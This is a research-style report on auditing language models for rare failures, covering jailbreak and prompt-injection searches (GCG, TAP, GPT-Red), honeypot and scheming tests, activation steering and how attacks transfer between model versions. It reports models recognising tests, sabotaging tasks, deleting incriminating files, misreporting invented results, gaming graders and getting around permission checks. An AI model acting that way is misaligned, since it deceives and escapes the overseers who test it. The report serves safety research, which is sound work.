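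Whether some of the other examples count as failures depends on how one reads the request. When asked in Chinese for a chatty essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood. That breaks the rule against claiming a life history, but a user who wants such an essay may well expect a first-person narrator. Llama produced racist and sexist text when asked for an advertisement that authentically reflected the attitudes of the 1950s. A natural question removes doubt about the input, but someone still has to decide whether the reply is a failure.

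A natural category can also be rare. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced categories with ten or more attributes, and the questions became more alike as it added attributes. Removing or changing attributes made the failures less common. To predict how often users will see a failure, an auditor also needs to know what share of real requests fall in the category.

### A worked checklist

Suppose a search reports that the cooking assistant, asked for a chatty 300-word post about onion soup, wrote that its grandmother had taught it the recipe. An auditor could check the finding in five steps, illustrated here with invented numbers.

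1. **Resample.** The search picked the original reply because it was bad, so the auditor sets it aside and draws 200 new replies to the same prompt. The judge flags 60, which gives a rate of 30%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. If it had flagged none, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. (If the reply came from an amplified model, the auditor would have to sample from the real model or reweight the result.)

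2. **Paraphrase.** The auditor writes 20 versions of the request and draws 50 replies to each. The judge flags 240 of the 1,000, spread over most of the versions, so the exact wording isn't responsible. A string of word fragments has no paraphrase, but the auditor can retype it, remove pieces and see which ones matter.

3. **Use a second judge.** It helps to decide in advance what a good reply looks like. *CART* (2026), a black-box red-teaming system, has the model that writes each test also write a complete safe answer. The auditor gives the second judge the same 1,000 replies, so that any disagreement comes from the judges and not from new samples. It rejects 100 of the 240 because those posts name a fictional blogger as the narrator. A person reads them and agrees, which leaves 140 failures, or 14%. The person also reads some replies that neither judge flagged, since both may have the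 same blind spot.

4. **Estimate how likely the input is.** No user may ever type the exact prompt again, so the auditor counts requests of the same kind. Among 100,000 logged requests, 50 ask for a chatty post about food. The expected rate is 50/100,000 × 0.14, or 7 failures per 100,000 requests. With a million requests a day, that makes about 70 failures a day. For a string of word fragments the count would be zero, and the auditor would ask instead whether an attacker could find the string and send it.

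5. **Compare with random inputs.** The auditor sends the assistant 10,000 requests drawn at random from the logs and puts the replies through the same two judges and human review. They confirm one failure, a rate of 0.01%, compared with 14% for the food posts. If the random requests had also failed 14% of the time, the assistant would have a general problem and the soup would have nothing to do with it. To judge the search method itself, the auditor needs a stricter control. If the search tried 50,000 prompts and reported the worst, random sampling should get 50,000 prompts and report its worst too.

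## Practice at AI companies and outside auditors

A developer has its model's weights and usually the earlier checkpoints, so it could run any of the searches described so far. Outside auditors have fewer options. In published accounts from 2025 and 2026, developers use internal signals for some jobs and ordinary sampling for others.

### Amplification before a release

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a new model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a use of logit-difference amplification on a commercial model. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its own training and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, using

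amplified logits = target + α × (target - previous)

Setting α to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5, and -1 gives the earlier model. ALE pushes away from the newer checkpoint to bring back failures that fine-tuning suppressed. Anthropic pushed the other way, which exaggerates whatever training added. If the earlier model makes a certain remark 1% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 makes it 10% of the time, a model amplified at α = 1 makes it about 55% of the time. This can expose a side effect of training, but it makes suppressed failures even rarer.

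One set of tests used synthetic honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to keep its job. Sonnet 4.5 pointed out more often than Sonnet 4 that such a scenario looked like a test. The amplified model did so even more often, and in many cases earlier in its response. On other tests, the most notable change was that the amplified model was blunter. When a user had the facts wrong, it sometimes began by offering a "reality check".

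Anthropic took the first result as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 might recognise a test internally even when it was unlikely to say so. It attributed the bluntness to training against flattery, which could make a model rude if taken too far. Both explanations are plausible, but users do not get the amplified model, and Anthropic did not convert the amplified rates into rates for Sonnet 4.5. *Diff Mining* points out that if the relevant tokens are very unlikely to begin with, amplification strong enough to bring them out may also make the text incoherent.

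A white-box experiment then tested whether recognising the test affected behaviour. On 100 honeypot prompts, Sonnet 4.5 never took a misaligned action, but it remarked on being tested more than 80% of the time. Anthropic steered its activations away from directions associated with fiction, fakery and testing. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1% and 5% for most of the others, and reached 8% to 9% at its highest. Steering along ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the network was not enough by itself to cause the misbehaviour. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts.

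The experiment suggests that the original score of 0 out of 100 depended partly on the model noticing the test. It is weaker evidence about how the released model fails, because the failures occurred under steering, which Anthropic acknowledges may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing out any of its usual reasoning.

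### Reading activations in 2026

Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become standard before release, and its system cards for two 2026 models describe more of these audits, using activations instead of amplified logits. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared labelled features across training checkpoints and found no particularly concerning patterns. It also repeated the steering experiment, and misaligned actions stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. But an activation oracle found signs of unspoken test awareness in many of the steered blackmail transcripts, so the near-zero rate doesn't show how the model would act if it took the situation to be real.

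Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It describes an investigator agent that used a natural language autoencoder to read activations from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. In one transcript, the model could not run code but wrote that one version of a game-playing program had won decisively in its runs. The decoded activations described the experiment as invented. The internal signal helped explain a failure that monitoring had already found, but it was not used to choose the next test.

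Much of the behavioural evidence comes from simulated conversations. Two investigator models each worked through about 2,100 scenarios, for roughly 4,100 investigations of each target. A trial by Treutlein and colleagues, using models trained to commit sabotage, suggests that Anthropic's pre-deployment audits would catch a model that did not try to hide its aims.

Companies can also use internal signals after release. Anthropic runs a probe on the activations from all Fable 5.1 traffic to flag conversations about hacking, and a second model then helps decide which to block. Anthropic uses the probe to detect misuse by customers, not to search for new failures.

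### How OpenAI trains an attacker

OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those of the developer or user. An attacker can type them into a chat or hide them in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model.

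OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the attacker, through a form of self-play. In each round, a defender model gets an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the final attack obeys the rules and achieves the goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing its task. Both models then update, so once the defender learns to resist one strategy, GPT-Red has to find another. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

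After each draft, GPT-Red may receive everything the defender did, the verdicts of judge models and often the log-probabilities of the defender's tokens. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but the log-probabilities make it grey-box in this report's terms. Their main comparisons vary the attacker and its access to the defender but never remove the log-probabilities alone, so they don't show how much this signal contributes.

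Feedback as a whole helps. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising an attack after each reply succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, especially with many attempts.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people and with a prompted GPT-5.5 at attacking GPT-5.1, using scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection contest. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying the target, its average success rate was about the same as the human contestants'. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The result is compatible with Nasr's competition, where people beat an automated search, because that competition pooled participants' successes instead of averaging them.

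In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked the same coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, with the same tools and three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Since both had the same access, GPT-Red's advantage came from its training in how to use it.

Attackers trained in this project also learned to exploit the grading. In one task, the system prompt banned symbols and pictograms. An attacker prompted the target model to reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such edge cases as common. OpenAI automatically rejects attacks that break the rules of the scenario, but this check doesn't catch cases where the attack is allowed and the grader is wrong.

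Other successes were clearly genuine. GPT-Red had only a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on the simulation, then attacked the deployed agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

In an early training run, GPT-Red attacked nine fixed defender models, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. OpenAI partly intended this, because it wanted GPT-Red to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

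OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. Because GPT-5.6 had trained against this attacker, the result is weaker evidence of how well it resists unfamiliar ones. In tests with the strongest GPT-Red attacks and with types of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors.

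### How Google DeepMind samples behaviour

GPT-Red tests whether a determined attacker can make a model fail. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) measures how often Gemini models misbehave when nobody is attacking them. It placed them in 17 simulated workplaces where they had some incentive to sabotage their task or their overseers. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, often because they played a role or pursued a goal too eagerly.

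This rate comes closer to measuring a propensity than GPT-Red's success rate does, but it still depends heavily on the scenarios. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a summary of the project, the rate rose to as much as 8% when the model running the simulation acted as a red-teamer. In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. An investigator agent found that removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%, and removing phrases about a powerful AI in a sandbox reduced it further. More generally, making the scenarios more realistic and removing the nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

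A sceptic could argue that most of the 2% to 3% is an artefact of melodramatic prompts. In the discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of the researchers replied that a model this sensitive to trigger phrases is misaligned in practice, because nobody will be able to keep every such phrase out of real use. The disagreement is partly about how often ordinary work contains anything like a threat to wipe the model's weights, and a simulation can't measure that.

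The same team therefore also built honeypots from Google's real internal code. In one, Gemini reviews a series of code changes that includes an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming models. The researchers planted no weakness, so an aligned model would have no reason to interfere. They concluded that current Gemini models don't seem coherently misaligned, but that prompts can push them to scheme in sophisticated ways.

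### The dispute over outside access

In a prominent 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with access to a model's weights, gradients and activations can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its outputs and fine-tune it to see what it can do. They also wanted auditors to have documentation and training data to help them decide what to test.

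Developers object to giving outside auditors weights or log-probabilities because of security and copying risks. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Even log-probabilities could help a rival imitate a model, because each query reveals the probabilities of many possible tokens and not just the token the model produced.

These objections are much stronger for some signals than for others. An auditor needs only one number per prompt to rank two prompts by how likely they make a chosen response, and a developer could return that number without revealing the full distribution. The developer could also run an amplified model on its own computers and give the auditor only the text. Gradient searches are harder to support this way, though RAILS searched without gradients.

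The evidence for deeper access also varies with the task. ALE needs the full next-token distributions of two checkpoints, which Reichherzer and colleagues say are available in developers' own audits and in audits of open-weight models. An outsider using a commercial interface usually can't get these distributions, and has no efficient substitute when failures are very rare. The case for deeper access is weaker when the task is to discover unknown behaviours, since the best tools in AuditBench used only text.

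Some of those text-based tools are becoming harder to use. Prefilling the start of a reply worked well in AuditBench when combined with a prompt generator, but Anthropic no longer makes this feature generally available to outside users for Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. The restriction can hinder safety audits, though it also closes off a route for attackers.

Reviewers with special arrangements get more access than ordinary customers, but not necessarily to a model's internal signals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. According to METR's statement in Anthropic's system card, it had ten business days of access through an API that showed the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR lists no log-probabilities, activations or weights,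 though it also used one source that it could not disclose. METR was judging how far the model could automate AI research, and benchmark scores are more useful for that than gradients would be. The same access and information would have been much less suitable for estimating how often a rare failure occurs.

Realistic test material may matter as much as internal signals. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude models recognised its sabotage tests much more often than Gemini recognised Google's. A researcher commenting on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* suggested that this was partly because the institute had adapted outside code to resemble Anthropic's, while Google could use its own internal code. The researcher also thought Claude models were more alert to tests in general. If the first explanation is right, an outsider with full access to the weights could still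 get misleading results from an unconvincing test.

### What zero failures can establish

Many of these audits report no failures at all. If n independent trials produce none, the highest failure rate p that the result leaves reasonably open, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. The limits below apply this formula to four published results. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the o4-mini result, which concerns a version that its developers had trained against scheming.

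| Test | Failures | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, research sabotage | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, honeypots | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, misgrading | 0 of 2,800 | 0.11% |
| Mythos 5.1, taking a rare action when asked | 0 of 4,000 | 0.075% |

Finding zero cases can be informative when the question is narrow. In the last test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to perform a harmless action 1% of the time, to see whether a model could deliberately misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. A model that followed the instruction would have acted about 40 times in 4,000 samples. Mythos 5.1 never took the action unless the prompt gave it a source of randomness or a procedure for making one, so it couldn't follow the instruction without that help.

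The same result of zero failures is weak evidence against very rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 attempts has a 67% chance of getting through 4,000 without failing. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A test of a few thousand samples could easily miss behaviour that rare. At the upper limit of o4-mini's failure rate, a million similar uses would still produce about 1,070 failures.

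When tests find no failures in either of two models, an auditor still can't tell which is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues give a Qwen example in which an auditor can't determine from a small sample of each checkpoint whether the fine-tuning helped. They also mention a reported rate of 0.0% in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Readers need the sample size to work out an upper limit on the true rate from such a figure.

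The formula assumes that the trials are random draws from the situations the auditor cares about, but the honeypots are invented scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised them as tests. Anthropic also had the model choose its most likely token at every step, so the zero result doesn't cover the less likely responses that users can get when the model samples. Angell and colleagues' direct counts on Llama-3.1-8B show how many failures can be missed by choosing only the most likely tokens.

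The formula doesn't apply to a guided search that finds no failures, because the search picks its own inputs and the result depends on how good the search is. In the experiments by Burzyński and colleagues, an auditor who relied on direct training might have thought Gemma was safe on four prohibited behaviours that the curriculum elicited.

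## Replaying findings on other versions of a model

A successful search produces a set of prompts that made one model fail. The easiest way to check a new version of the model is a replay, which sends it those prompts without searching again. A replay needs only the new version's text responses, even if the original search used gradients or activations.

The likely result of a replay depends on how the two models are related. A fine-tuned copy starts from the same weights as the original. A model of another size in the same family is usually trained on similar data but has its own weights. In the next generation, developers may change the data, the architecture and the safety training together. A model from another developer may share little with the original beyond text that both developers collected from the internet.

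### Why a failed replay doesn't prove a repair

Suppose an auditor runs the same search on an old and a new version, then sends each set of prompts to both. The success rates, which are invented, come out like this:

| Prompts found on | Tried on the old version | Tried on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40% | 2% |
| New version | 3% | 38% |

The new search shows that the new version is almost as easy to break as the old one, but each set of prompts works on only one version. If the developers had removed the weakness, the bottom-right figure would be low as well. An auditor who only replayed the old prompts would see success fall from 40% to 2% and might wrongly conclude that the developers had fixed the problem.

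*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small defensive add-on for five open models. On Mistral-7B, suffixes that GCG had found on other models succeeded 36% of the time before the defence and 1.1% after it. A fresh run of GCG on the defended model succeeded on 40% of requests, down from 76%. The defence helped in both tests, but replaying old suffixes alone would have greatly overstated its protection.

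A replay can also fail by chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when a judge scored ten responses to each prompt, the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If a prompt causes a failure half the time, a single replay on an unchanged model will make the failure seem fixed half the time. The auditor therefore needs several fresh responses from both the old model and the new one.

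An auditor can also reuse a trained search policy on another model, instead of the prompts it found. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a policy trained on Llama-3 and then used on Mistral without retraining. Depending on its settings, it reached 86% or 98% of the success rate of a policy trained on Mistral. The policy composes new attacks for Mistral, so this result doesn't show that the attacks found on Llama-3 would have worked there.

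### Fine-tuned copies and new training runs

Prompts found on one model tend to carry over best to other versions of that model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on several released models and tried the resulting prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. These prompts worked significantly better on those versions than prompts from unrelated models did. A linear classifier could also use the released model's hidden activations to separate prompts that would carry over from those that wouldn't.

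They measure transfer as the share of all prompts that succeed on both models. If half the prompts succeed on the first model and 80% of those also succeed on the second, the measure gives 40%. An auditor deciding whether to trust a replay wants the 80% figure, which is the share of the first model's successes that carry over.

Fine-tuning designed to defend a model can also stop old prompts from working. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes found on three families of base models often succeeded on those models but never on copies with a defensive adapter. This result is only weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning for a new task, which isn't designed to block such prompts.

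Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* to find out how much whether a jailbreak works on another model depends on shared weights. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, changing only the order of the safety-training examples. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 public jailbreak prompts. They counted a prompt as a reliable failure for a model if at least 90% of its responses were not refusals.

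| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates, prompt by prompt | Reliable failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The training data but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The strict cut-off probably explains much of why the figure is only 75.0% for models that behave almost identically. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of 90% has only a 68% chance of producing at least 18 non-refusals out of 20 in a new sample. The fairer reading is that a new pretraining run lowers the figure by about 14 points, and different data lowers it by only about two more.

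Even repeating a run from the same random seed produced a model with noticeably different weaknesses (correlation 0.844). The attack template that worked best on one model, out of 91, still worked best in 67% of pairs of models after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A developer who retrains from scratch should therefore expect some different failures even if nothing else has changed.

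Replays are still useful in this setting, because the top 10% of prompts on one model worked only about 7% less often after a new training run on the same data. The drop may be larger for guided searches, because Chang's prompts came from public collections, whereas a gradient search fits its prompts to one set of weights. The models also had at most 1 billion parameters, and the judge missed many refusals. An audit of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

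### Other sizes in the same family

Hofer and colleagues used GCG, a gradient-guided method, on Qwen3-4B to write prompt injections for emails, files and other data that an agent reads. They then tested the injections on larger models from the same family. Some injections targeted a single task, while "universal" ones had to work on many. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action, so the success rates don't depend on a judge's opinion.

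| Target | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the source | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The universal injections started with a lower success rate than the single-task ones but kept more of it on every larger Qwen model. On Qwen3-32B they kept about three quarters, compared with two fifths for the single-task injections. Because each universal injection had to work on many tasks, the search may have been less likely to exploit quirks of a single prompt.

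The source rates are high partly because the researchers replayed only injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B. Across all 80 combinations of task and attack goal, GCG succeeded about 23% to 24% of the time. In a separate test on two of the four task types, GCG did about as well with random token swaps as with gradients, so token searches in general may transfer poorly.

The failed replay on GPT-5 didn't mean that GPT-5 was safe. Hofer's team also attacked it with TAP, a black-box search in which an attacker model branches out from its most promising prompts. Universal TAP injections succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, and at least one of four searches succeeded on 30% of the combinations. The replayed GCG injections succeeded less than 1% of the time. (The two tests differ in the search method as well as in whether the search was new.)

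In older models, suffixes could fail to transfer even between neighbouring sizes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that GCG suffixes optimised on Llama2-7B-Chat didn't work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or the other way round. But many of them barely worked on the model they were optimised on, so their failure to transfer can't show much about how the two models differ. Three suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of three suffixes optimised on both models together, two got no harmful replies from either.

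A smaller model can also look safer because it is less capable. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that small models often fail to follow complicated jailbreak instructions and give off-target or incoherent answers. If a prompt stops working on a smaller version, the auditor should check whether the model refused the prompt or couldn't follow it.

### The next generation

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, June 2026; revised November) is the most detailed comparison of model generations and covers four from Google's open Gemma family. Its search sorts attacks into 288 combinations of strategy, encoding and type of harm, keeps the best attack in each, and mutates these to make new ones. A judge model's score guides the search, so the study tests replaying attacks between generations but not the value of internal signals.

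Mitra ran the search three times on each generation, then replayed the saved attacks on the other three generations. Saved attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time in the new searches and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time in the replays. The table shows three of the four generations and a baseline of 400 harmful requests sent with no attack.

| Target | Plain requests | New search | Attacks from other generations |
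|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 4.7% to 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 4.5% to 6.7% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.4% to 2.8% |

Attacks found on Gemma 3 succeeded on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time. Gemma 4 appeared 14 times harder to break in the replay, but less than three times harder in the new search. Gemma 4 does seem safer than Gemma 3, but the replay greatly overstates the improvement.

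On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the replayed attacks did worse than plain requests. The mix of harmful topics differs between the two tests, so this comparison is rough. Still, the attacks seem to have kept little or none of their advantage on those models.

The first version of the study reported much higher transfer because it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, replayed attacks succeeded 44% to 52% of the time on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. Most of those replies contained nothing harmful. The revision counts a reply as a success only if the judge labels it both non-refusing and harmful. The old measure had overstated harmful success by a factor of 6 to 16 for replayed attacks, compared with 2 to 3 for attacks on the model they came from. An auditor using it would have concluded that old attacks often still work on a new generation, although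 they rarely produced harmful replies there.

Mitra also withdrew the first version's claims of statistical significance. With three searches per model, there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. The most extreme division and its mirror image make up 2 of the 20, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10. Every Gemma 3 search still succeeded more often than every Gemma 2 search, which suggests that safety got worse from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. But the generations also differ in size and in whether they can process images, so their age may not be the cause. The judge is another weakness, since a larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful labels it checked.

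*JailMeter* tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found a more regular pattern, with attacks generally succeeding less often on newer releases. Given the Gemma results, this pattern may not hold for every release.

### When the attacker changes as well

Searching again on each version avoids the problem with replays only if the search stays the same. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares Anthropic's Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. It uses two black-box attacks, TAP and PAP. In PAP, an attacker model rewrites the request once in a persuasive style, without access to any replies. An attack succeeds if at least four of five judge models classify the reply as harmful.

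The success rate tripled between the two versions, from 2.72% to 8.19%. But Franco had also replaced the attacker model, which leaves half of this table empty:

| Attacker model | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.72% | not run |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not run | 8.19% |

The newer attacker might have tripled the success rate on Fable 5 as well, in which case Fable 5.1 is no weaker, or it might have made no difference, in which case the whole change is due to the target. The data fit both explanations. For TAP, Franco also changed the model that scores replies during the search. The judges saw only the attempts that this scorer had flagged, so the change could have affected which successes they confirmed.

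Franco acknowledges the problem but argues that the attacker is unlikely to explain everything, partly because a stronger attacker should help both attacks about equally. The study reports that PAP's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while TAP's didn't rise at all among requests the models answered. But in the study's own table, TAP's rate rose from 9.74% to 12.07%.

The assumption behind the argument is also doubtful, because a better attacker can help much more with one kind of attack than another. When Hofer's team replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 36.6% to 44.6% for single-task injections, but from 10.7% to 45.2% for universal ones. PAP gets only one try and no feedback, so it may depend heavily on the attacker's skill.

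Another of Franco's arguments is more persuasive. TAP's success on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, and we wouldn't expect a stronger attacker to make a model look safer. So some of the difference between the versions is probably real, at least in that category. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle much of the question, but Franco hasn't done this.

### Another developer's model

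*From Models to Services* (2026) restates the original GCG results from 2023, in which suffixes found on open models succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. These results made transfer between developers look easy, but other researchers soon found that the pattern wasn't general.

Meade and colleagues generated suffixes using three groups of source models from the original work, then tried the suffixes on 13 open models. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which had little safety training. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, which were trained on human or AI preferences, the average increase in harmful replies was zero. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They judged replies with a model instead of a list of refusal phrases, which makes their test stricter than the original.

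Transfer between two models can work better in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Replaying findings in only one direction may therefore give a misleading idea of how much the two models have in common.

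Ball's team looked for the cause in each model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. For a particular request and suffix, they calculated

push = (activation without the suffix - activation with it) · refusal direction

A large push away from the refusal direction means that the suffix makes the request look less like something to refuse. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that started out less aligned with the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its effect varied between models. An auditor with the new version's weights could work out that version's refusal direction and then calculate a suffix's push before sampling any replies.

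Overall similarity between models is a less dependable guide. Wertheizer's team measured how similarly pairs of models arrange the same harmful requests in their activations. Within a family, this similarity was strongly correlated with how well GCG attacks transferred (rank correlation 0.91). Between families the correlation was -0.34, so similarity might help an auditor choose among sibling models but not among models from different developers.

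### Transfer to other requests

A suffix can also transfer from one request to another on the same model, but this doesn't guarantee that it will work on a different model. Ball's team studied both kinds of transfer, using GCG to generate 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Some suffixes failed on the request they were meant for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred within a model.

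Wertheizer's team found signs that too much optimisation can hurt transfer between requests. They tried 15 suffixes on Mistral-7B with 29 requests that the suffixes weren't designed for. Suffixes with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. The researchers suggest that the low-loss suffixes had become too specialised.

Fifteen suffixes are too few to be sure, and they came from five source models, so some were tested on a different model as well as a different request. Equal losses may also mean different things on different models. In a more controlled test, the team stopped GCG on Mistral after different numbers of steps and tried the resulting suffixes on eight new requests. The suffixes succeeded 30.0% of the time after 10 steps and 36.2% after 500, so further optimisation added little but didn't hurt.

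These results may not apply to other models. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, suffixes worked on new requests less than 1% of the time. The evidence that long searches reduce transfer *between models* is also limited. It includes one of the original GCG runs, where success on other models peaked about halfway through.

### Signal-guided findings on successive releases

Few published experiments take failures found with a model's internal signals and replay them on the next release. The Gemma and Fable studies compare releases, but their searches were black-box. The main tests of gradient-guided prompts try them on models of a different size or from a different developer, rather than on a later release.

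Li and colleagues ran one of the closest tests, using activations to write prompt injections. They trained a classifier to recognise activations associated with successful attacks, then edited prompts one token at a time, favouring edits that the classifier rated as promising. They took the activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried the prompts on both, on the earlier Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and on GPT-4o-mini. The average success rate was 49.6%, but this combines results on the source models with results on older releases and another developer's model. The test also replays prompts from newer releases on older ones, while a developer usually needs to know whether failures found in an older release persist in a newer one.

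Prompts from the investigator model trained on Llama-3.1 8B's log-probabilities also worked on the later Llama-3.3 70B. This tests the more useful direction, from an older model to a newer one. But Llama-3.3 70B is also much larger, so the result can't isolate the effect of a new release.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which often receives its target's log-probabilities, produced attacks that succeeded more often on earlier GPT-5 models than on later ones. But Wallace and colleagues had trained every production model since GPT-5.2 against precursors of GPT-Red, so the replay doesn't show how well the attacks would work after ordinary retraining.

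For a direct test, researchers would run a guided search and a black-box search on one release, with equal budgets, and resample the failures from both. They would then replay both sets on the next release. If the signals had led the guided search to quirks of the old weights, its findings should disappear more often. The researchers would then repeat both searches on the new release, since different prompts might still trigger some of the failures that seemed to disappear.
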